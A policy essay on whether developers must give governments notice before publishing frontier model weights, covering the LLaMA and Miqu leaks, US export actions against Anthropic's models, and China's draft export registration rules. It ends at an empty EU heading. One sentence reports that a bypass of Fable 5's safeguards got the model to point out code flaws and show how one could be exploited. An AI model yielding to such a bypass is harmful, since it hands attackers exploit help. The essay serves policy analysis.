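In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta decided case by case which researchers could download it, under a noncommercial licence that it said would help "prevent misuse". The restriction lasted about a week, until someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March (the date given in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). After that, Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) pointed out,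 anyone could download the model, alter it and use it however they wanted.

Meta asked websites to take down copies of its leaked model on copyright grounds, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. These requests could not stop people sharing the model over BitTorrent. Meta did not deny the leak, but it defended its way of releasing models, telling Vice that the approach balanced "responsibility and openness".

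Three months later, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They asked nine questions, including how many researchers had received access and what Meta had done to track the copies. The letter imposed no penalty. The senators also seemed unsure how far to accept Meta's description of the event as a leak, because the company's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. A government trying to enforce a notice commitment would face the same doubt whenever a developer that favoured open models reported a theft.

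Even this letter met resistance. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called it a threat to open source and part of a "politics of intimidation". Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting on the day of the report, according to VentureBeat's article of the same name. The letter itself included a paragraph on the benefits of open-source AI. Many people who might have supported a punishment also valued what the leak had made available.

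The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face and someone shared a link on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that some users suspected Mistral of secretly leaking its own model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that its weights were stored as less precise numbers to save memory. Mistral identified the type of culprit within days, so attribution seems to have been fairly easy here.

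Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not demand the removal of the files. Mistral may have dealt with the customer privately, but it took no further public action.

### Why punishers relent

Mistral's leniency was probably sensible. A lawsuit would not have made Miqu secret again, and it would have annoyed the people whose goodwill the company wanted. Mensch called Miqu an old model, which the company had trained from Meta's Llama 2. But it was still useful to others, and in most early tests by users it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

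*Might consider attribution*, the discussion below Mensch's comment, records their reaction. Many users praised Mistral for its response. Several also asked for the original, more precise weights, one of them because "the cat is out of the bag", and another said that people had already converted the leaked copy back to the larger format several times. When one user objected that the model was stolen and that a games company in the same position would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued, others mocked him. These were enthusiasts on one website, so they do not represent all of Mistral's customers, but they were the kind of users whose disapproval might have discouraged a leak.

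A government that received no notice of a dangerous frontier model would have stronger reasons to punish than Mistral had. It would also expect to deal with the developer again, and leniency would invite another breach. But some of its reasons to act disappear once the weights are out. Punishment will not recover the weights, imposing it has its own drawbacks, and the government's own agencies and companies may already be using the model.

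Developers can foresee this. Suppose everyone would notice an early public release and know who was responsible, but developers expect the government to relent half the time. Then p is 0.5, and the penalty needed in the earlier example is 80. If the government relented only one time in ten, a penalty of 36 would be enough. A threat of automatic punishment therefore deters developers more than a larger threat that depends on a decision after the release.

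### What the developer can still lose

These problems can be overstated. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which Tse and colleagues think concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors, at least at the frontier. Governments can sometimes deny those actors chips or cloud services, so they keep some control after the weights are published.

This control is incomplete, however, because well-resourced actors include hostile states and successful criminal groups, the users a government may fear most. Tse and colleagues also point out that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for people with fewer skills. Compression lowers the hardware cost. In the Miqu discussion, one user reported running the model on a rented server for $30 a month and getting answers to short requests in under a minute. Miqu was far smaller than today's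 largest open models, but developers also publish smaller versions of those.

A developer can also withhold later models, technical support and hosted services from a customer that leaked its weights. Losing access to later models is a serious threat because models go out of date quickly. Suppose a customer would gain 50 by passing the weights on, but values its access to later models at 60. At p = 0.9 its expected loss is 54, enough to deter it without any fine. At p = 0.2 the expected loss is only 12. This threat suits cases like Miqu, where the owner could tell whose copy had leaked.

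Withholding later models does not work in the same way against the developer, which trains them itself. Other parties would have to withhold things the developer cannot make alone, such as chips, cloud capacity, government contracts or advance notice of their own releases. Releasing the weights does not make any of these freely available, so other parties could still withhold them afterwards.

The best reason for optimism may be that large developers have a lot to lose. If R is $500 million instead of $20 million, a 10% chance of punishment is enough to offset a gain of $50 million, even without a fine. Large companies also depend on regulators in other matters. The senators reminded Meta that it was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the US Federal Trade Commission. A company in that position might keep its word even about a private transfer that would probably stay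 hidden.

But R includes only the cooperation that partners would actually withdraw. Although a large developer has more business to lose, its size also protects it, because its partners may depend on it. Customers may have built their products around its models, and a government may rely on it for defence work. If they would give up only a tenth of that $500 million in business, R falls to $50 million, and at p = 0.2 the expected loss is $10 million.

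## What notice do US rules require?

No federal rule appears to require a developer to give notice before it publishes a frontier model's weights. The US federal government has mostly relied on asking for notice, which often works because large developers depend on regulators. It runs a voluntary review of the most capable models, and in June 2026 it used its export powers against Anthropic. State laws require developers to publish reports, but these can appear on the day of release. The closest American precedent for requiring notice but not permission comes from encryption software.

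### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, giving a group of agencies 60 days to design a review of powerful models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The decision is based only on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so the review would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

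A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The 30 days count back from the partners' access, not the public launch. If a developer plans to open a model to partners on 1 March and to everyone on 15 March, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 44 days before the public launch.

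Thirty days is a maximum, so a single day of access would fit the order's wording. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who had lobbied against those drafts, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said the people he had talked to at the White House meant the order to cover only models that represent a large step in cyber capability, not each new version of an existing model.

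The order does not require developers to take part or penalise those that don't, whereas China's registration rule for AI services is compulsory. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. That list does not mention a duty to notify, but nothing in the order creates one. The order also sets no waiting period before release, so a developer that gave the government access and then released the model ten days later would break no rule. The developer also could not sue under the order if an agency mishandled its model, because the final section denies everyone enforceable rights against the government.

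The order also tells the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. This part of the order has drawn less notice but may matter more to defenders. Because slow repair limits what advance notice can achieve, a body like this would be a sensible recipient of notices. Whether it receives advance notice of open-weight models depends on the framework that the agencies wrote.

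### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Officials met AI companies again on 3 December, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* are part of a separate voluntary accord. They concern auditors and internal controls, not notice before a release.

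*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the vetting would focus on top American products and would not apply to open-weight models. Hess describes the exemption more narrowly, as one for open-weight models made by US companies. The difference may not matter much, since a voluntary scheme for American developers would not cover a company like Z.ai.

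If the reports are right, the government gets early access to closed models, which their developers could still withdraw after release, but not to open models, which nobody can recall. There was a case for exempting open models in early August. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that these models did not yet offer the capabilities of the best American ones, and reviewing weaker models would delay developers for little benefit. But that case depends on the gap staying wide, and before the end of the month Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser test. A capability threshold without an exemption would also have left out the weaker open models, but it would have started to cover them once they caught up.

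Because the framework is secret, it is a poor basis for commitments by anyone outside a small group. A coalition from the left and the right called for its publication in September. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the big ones, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer cannot promise to follow rules it has never seen. Semafor partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and defence and is worth keeping private. That would justify keeping the tests secret, but less clearly the length of the review or the kinds of model it covers.

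In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) makes the same distinction using older export rules, under which the government published thresholds, such as an encryption product's key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. She asks when the review period starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. For the last, she proposes a maximum period followed by release by default, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This is close to the standstill in the illustrative clause. She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what resulted, so that outsiders could see whether reviews finish in time to be useful.

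De Mooy also mentions a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If the report is right, the instruction cannot have covered all of them, since those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out later.

### The pressure behind the voluntary process

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to a company's models without any framework. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. This requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to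 suspend access* (2026), and had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. It could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Steptoe describes it as a trick that got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit one. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

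The episode suggests that giving a government notice may not prevent it from acting after a model is released. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before its release and had worked with them to reduce the risks. The government still acted after the launch, on information that seems to have reached it later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

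On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The letter of 26 June includes something like a notice commitment. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic must give the government a release date, share test results or only hold discussions.

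OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. Steptoe reports that about 20 organisations approved by the White House got the flagship version and that others had no way to apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

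The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary process into licensing. Officials decided who got the model early and when everyone else could have it, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center strongly opposes the administration, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant this power with conditions, including disclosure and court review.

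The licensing label seems about right for large American companies with hosted models. OpenAI might have agreed to a 12-day preview without any threat, so the GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence than the Fable 5 case. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon will probably agree to the next request. The government raised the loss from non-cooperation without passing a law or setting a fine.

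None of this is easy to apply to published weights. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it held the only copies of the weights. The government would have to apply the pressure to an open-weight developer before the release.

### Is hosted access an export?

The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic depended on treating access to a hosted model as an export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control what companies may send abroad. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may still do without one.

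The case against the government is strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

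Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions on remote access to software between 2009 and 2014. Companies have relied on them to treat such access as not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign person worldwide.

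Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the opposing view that export controls have always reached intangible technology, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The government might also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If questions alone can extract much of what a model can do, it is harder to distinguish using a model from receiving it. Harvard Law Review replies that the same reasoning would cover object code, which the regulations exclude. That seems the better argument under the existing text, though Congress or BIS could change it.

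A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to rule on. Other companies would then have to plan without knowing whether the government has this power.

According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. A private transfer to a foreign customer therefore looks much more like an ordinary export than a chat with Fable does. But Mayer Brown raises a difficulty about the models in general. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item.

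If Commerce has authority over such transfers, a duty to notify it would be very useful, because Commerce could respond with an "is informed" letter and stop the transfer.

### Export rules for weights

The US government has written one rule specifically for model weights. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to BIS's list of controlled items, under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a December 2024 draft, which required a licence to export or re-export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or to transfer them within a country. BIS believed that no such model existed yet.

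The draft excluded open-weight models because its drafters judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. The licensing threshold would also rise as open models improved, because a closed model would need no licence if it was less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, however much computing power its developer had used. The illustrative clause makes the same comparison.

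No developer has had to seek a licence under 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the whole rule, which also capped chip exports by country. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says it remains subject to a policy of non-enforcement. Both accounts can be correct if the government announced the rescission before formally removing the text. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a common threshold, using another part of the list that temporarily holds newly controlled items, instead of writing to companies one at a time.

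Open releases benefit from a much older exclusion. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, published technology and software are mostly outside export control, and posting them on a public website counts as publishing. A developer might therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to post them publicly. The exclusion protects science and open debate, and was written with papers and programs in mind. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used it for Fable. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic had given many people access to the software but had given nobody a copy.

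Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, where a few parties control something scarce. Two candidates are the chips and data centres that the largest models need, and the period before publication, when a single developer still holds the weights. Unlike controls on chips, controls on the weights before publication can hardly work without notice.

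### Notice without permission: encryption

Encryption software is an exception to the rule on published material, and its regulation is the best American model for a notice duty. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption much like a weapon and required a licence even to post source code online. In 2000, after legal challenges and pressure from industry, it began to let programmers publish encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it.

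The publisher only has to email BIS and the NSA the web address of the code or send them a copy. Neither agency has to reply, and the publisher does not have to wait. The 2000 rule required the email by the time of export, so a programmer could send it and publish the code immediately afterwards. The government learned what was available but had no time to prepare. A weights rule modelled on this one would also have to include a waiting period before release.

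The way the rule enforces notice is more useful. Publishing encryption code takes it outside the export rules only if the publisher has given notice by email. There is no separate fine for failing to send the email, but without notice the code remains a controlled item, and putting it on the internet may count as an unlicensed export. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

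BIS could in principle do the same for weights by creating a category like 4E091 that included open models and exempting any release that the developer had announced 30 days before. The developer would not need permission, but it would have to show that it had given notice. But the civil penalty would be weak. A free download has no obvious transaction value, so the maximum might stay near $300,000, far less than the $50 million gain in the earlier example. The threat of prison for executives might be a stronger deterrent, though prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation. The rule would matter to foreign developers only if their models fell under US export law and they had something to lose in the United States.

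In March 2021 BIS narrowed the encryption notice duty to source code with "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means secret or home-made methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Most open-source projects use standard methods, so they no longer have to send notice. The government had collected emails about software that worked in well-known ways for two decades before deciding it could do without most of them. This suggests that a notice duty should be narrow from the start, because the government would probably end up narrowing a duty to report every open model too.

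### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer than any federal rule to a general duty to report on frontier models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not require advance notice, since a developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights.

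Its definition of deployment suits weights better. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. This covers many private transfers as well as open releases, but excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. A state that wanted advance notice could keep most of this law but require notice a set number of days before deployment instead of "concurrently with" it. The attorney general can already seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, though that is still small compared with the gain in the earlier example.

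SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents after they happen, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The illustrative clause would require a report within three days of any theft, because defenders need to know about it before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it too lets a developer publish its report at deployment. It is stricter than California's law about incidents, which large developers must report within 72 hours. Any other state measure, including Illinois's SB 315, requires advance notice only if its text sets an interval between the report and the release.

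### The free-speech objection

A state or federal law that did set a notice period would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks publication in advance. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel applied this doctrine to software and found that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

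The First Amendment objection is harder to make for weights than for source code. People write and read source code, but weights are produced by training, and nobody can read billions of numbers for their meaning. In this respect weights resemble object code. Still, researchers publish weights to share findings, and others study them to learn how models work, so a court might well give their publication some protection. Harvard Law Review traces export law's exclusion for widely available software to First Amendment values of free access to information.

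The usual reply is that the government may regulate what software does without regulating what it expresses. The court in *Junger* accepted that code's function matters in weighing the government's interest, and it pointed to a less demanding test than the one for censorship. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden much more speech than it needs to. A notice duty meets this test fairly well because it applies to a model based on measured cyber or biological capability rather than the opinions in its answers, and no official can refuse permission.

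The standstill is the weaker part because it delays publication, even if only for a fixed time. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down a Dearborn, Michigan, rule that required people to apply 30 days before holding a march, finding the period far longer than the city needed. People often march in response to the news, and a march loses its point after a month, which is seldom true of a model release. But the case shows that judges will ask why the period is 30 days. A government could answer by pointing to the three weeks or so that its evaluators take. It would have more trouble defending 90 days for every covered model, and even more if it had no plan for using the time.

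A voluntary commitment avoids most of this, since a developer is free to promise to wait, but only if the promise is in fact voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not use threats of legal action to make private parties suppress speech on the government's behalf. A developer that agreed to delay an open release after receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic could argue that it had no choice.

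## What notice do China and the EU require?

China requires developers to register some exports of AI technology with the government beforehand, and Chinese developers appear to be registering open-weight releases too. The European Union (EU) requires developers to tell the European Commission, its executive body, when a model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Both duties are compulsory, unlike the federal review in the United States, but neither requires developers to wait a fixed period before publishing weights.

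### China's registration duty

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The additions are a draft, but from that day until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on MOFCOM's online platform.

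Companies can easily confuse the draft rules with their current duties. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) points out that having to register a technology does not mean the government has already restricted it. Companies also cannot yet rely on the draft's exemptions.

MOFCOM explained the duty in a question-and-answer text, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Exporters judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, and they must also register exports that they have begun but not finished. They have to register when they

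- transfer ownership of the technology abroad,
- license technology in China for use abroad,
- let a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China, or
- do anything else that MOFCOM specifies.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of licensing for use abroad. The foreign-control trigger covers takeovers in which nobody copies or moves a file. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces this trigger to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had already moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review led to the reversal of that deal.

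Registration before export is a change from the older rules, under which exporters of unrestricted technology registered a contract only after it took effect, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. MOFCOM similarly says it wants to understand the demand for these exports and guard against potential risks.

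The registration contains less information than defenders would want. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the main items as the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. These details suit a sale, but an openly released model is available to everyone for free. The list does not include test results, so MOFCOM may learn that a model is being exported but not how dangerous it is. Foreign governments and software maintainers receive none of this information.

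### Which models China covers

The draft entry on large models covers their core technology, including weights, source code, architecture and key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. It applies if a model meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it,
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or
- it ranks in the global top ten.

No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test has more effect, because four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba has since said it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to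 The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a developer could design a model to stay just below the parameter limit.

The ranking test is much vaguer. ChinaTalk reports that a model could meet it by placing in the top ten on a single measure, such as overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking body. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), the test uses the model's rank at the time of export. A new model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public rank, so a developer that wanted to publish weights on launch day would have to guess where it would place. If the developer first offered the model through an API, others could test and rank it before the weights came out.

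None of these tests measures danger directly. By ChinaTalk's figures, GLM-5.3 falls below both numerical thresholds despite its cyber capability. A similar model might still have to be registered because of its rank, or because of separate entries on AI that finds software flaws and AI that generates malicious code. It is unclear whether those entries would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

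Two more entries depend on training data. Akin lists a proposed ban on exporting models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and a licence requirement for those trained on "important data". The Straits Times describes the two-trillion test as applying only to models trained on important data, which would greatly narrow the test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and training data as separate grounds for control, and their reading seems more reliable because they go through the draft entry by entry.

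### Does publishing weights count as an export?

Publishing a covered model's weights appears to require a licence under Announcement 48, although the announcement is not explicit on this point. An open licence lets people abroad use technology developed in China, which meets the condition for licensing. MOFCOM's registration form also includes a question about the circumstances of exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code that companies share within a corporate group.

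The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, but this exclusion probably does not cover the release itself. MOFCOM refers to technology that has already become public, and it separately promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology. Open releases would not need a licence if they were outside the rules. The main counterargument, that the exclusion covers a release because weights become public the moment a developer posts them, is therefore weak. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* also interprets the proposal as treating the release of a new model as an export that the government clears automatically.

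Developers seem to have reached the same conclusion quickly. By 23 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster had reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the new system worked smoothly, but MiniMax confirmed its part, saying it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recently released models and some forthcoming ones. MOFCOM therefore got notice of the forthcoming models before their weights were released.

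According to ChinaTalk, neither company had released a model above two trillion parameters. They may have registered because of a high ranking, because a larger model was on the way, or as a precaution. Registering as a precaution would be a change, since Mondaq's 2025 article reports that companies with restricted technology rarely applied for a licence on their own initiative, partly because the catalogue's descriptions were so hard to apply. It makes sense for well-known developers to be more careful now that MOFCOM is watching AI closely, but smaller companies may not follow them. Akin still considered the scope of the registration duty unsettled on 20 November.

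At most a week passed between the announcement and the report that both companies had registered and finished their releases. MOFCOM's published explanation sets no interval between registering and exporting, so a developer could apparently do both on the same day, leaving no time for a three-week evaluation like CAISI's.

### What licences would change

Under China's existing rules for restricted technology, an exporter applies to the provincial commerce authority before signing a contract. If the application passes a technical review, the exporter signs the contract and then applies for the licence. This procedure does not suit an open release, which has no contract and no single buyer.

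MOFCOM proposes automatic licences instead. It describes the result as basically 即报即出, or "report and export at once". *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, describes it as letting exports proceed upon registration. For open releases, the final rules could therefore work much like the American email duty for encryption code, with the government receiving notice but having no time to act on it. But MOFCOM has not published all the details, and an authority that issues automatic licences could later make them less automatic. The automatic licences would also cover only restricted technology, so they would not help a developer whose model fell under one of the proposed bans.

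Private transfers would face stricter rules. Giving a covered model's weights to a foreign customer would require a licence, even if the Chinese company kept the intellectual property. Putting the weights on the company's own cloud servers abroad would also count as an export, but the company could get an automatic licence because it would keep control of them. A hospital in Singapore that wanted its own copy of a covered model might therefore have to wait for a technical review, unless the developer published the weights. American export law also treats publication more leniently than private transfer. China's version makes some sense as industrial policy, since open models have won Chinese companies many users abroad, but it is a backwards way to limit dangerous capabilities.

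Hosted access through an API, app or website would stay outside the controls. The US government took the opposite position when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. MOFCOM would also exempt "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, which could become a loophole because a phone or laptop that runs a model holds a copy of its weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight" in detail, and warn companies not to rely on the label alone.

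### Penalties in China

MOFCOM's explanation of the registration duty lists no penalty for ignoring it. But under China's technology trade regulations, last amended in 2020, MOFCOM can confiscate the illegal income from exporting restricted technology without a licence and fine the exporter one to five times that amount. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. These penalties would clearly apply to covered models only once the revised catalogue was in force. Even then, the fine would be badly suited to open releases, because it is a multiple of illegal income and a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from the export.

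Informal pressure is probably a bigger deterrent. OhmyNews reports that the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist in March 2026 and barred them from leaving the country. Chinese developers also need government permission to offer their services at home. In the earlier condition, F may be close to zero for an open release, while R, the value of future cooperation, is very large.

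MOFCOM could respond to a worrying registration by temporarily banning or restricting the export. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law allows this for a particular technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. Because the developer does not have to wait, MOFCOM would have to act before the weights went online. A telephone call might be enough to delay a release by a large Chinese company, but the rule itself does not guarantee a delay.

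### The rush to publish

According to ChinaTalk, China's draft gives developers a reason to release model weights before the licensing rules become final. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, so a company with a model above the thresholds could avoid the rules by releasing its weights before then.

Some companies had much longer than the one-month consultation to prepare. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in July, describes a Reuters report that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, officials began working on the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers quoted in that article compared the published version with a draft from some months earlier and found that officials had adopted several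 of the companies' suggestions. Consultation probably improved the rules, but it also gave the best-informed developers the most time to publish models before any new rules applied.

There is no clear evidence that anyone rushed to publish weights early. The promise of automatic licences reduces the incentive, since a company that expects approval on the day it applies gains little by hurrying. A company that doubts the promise has more reason to rush, as does one whose model might fall under a proposed ban. The interim duty helps a little, because a developer that publishes early must still register first.

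A 30-day standstill would give developers a much stronger incentive to publish early, because they could avoid the delay by publishing before the rule took effect. If lawmakers announced it three months ahead, developers with nearly finished models would have three months to release them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the duty from the day of the announcement to all weights not yet public, much as MOFCOM did with registration. Developers might still act on rumours, and a rule that takes effect immediately gives honest companies no time to prepare. One advantage of a voluntary commitment is that a developer can sign it before it has a model worth rushing out.

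The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the amendments proposed. Parts of the article appear to date from the consultation, so it is not strong evidence. If the rules are still a draft, the interim registration duty continues.

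### The EU's notification duty

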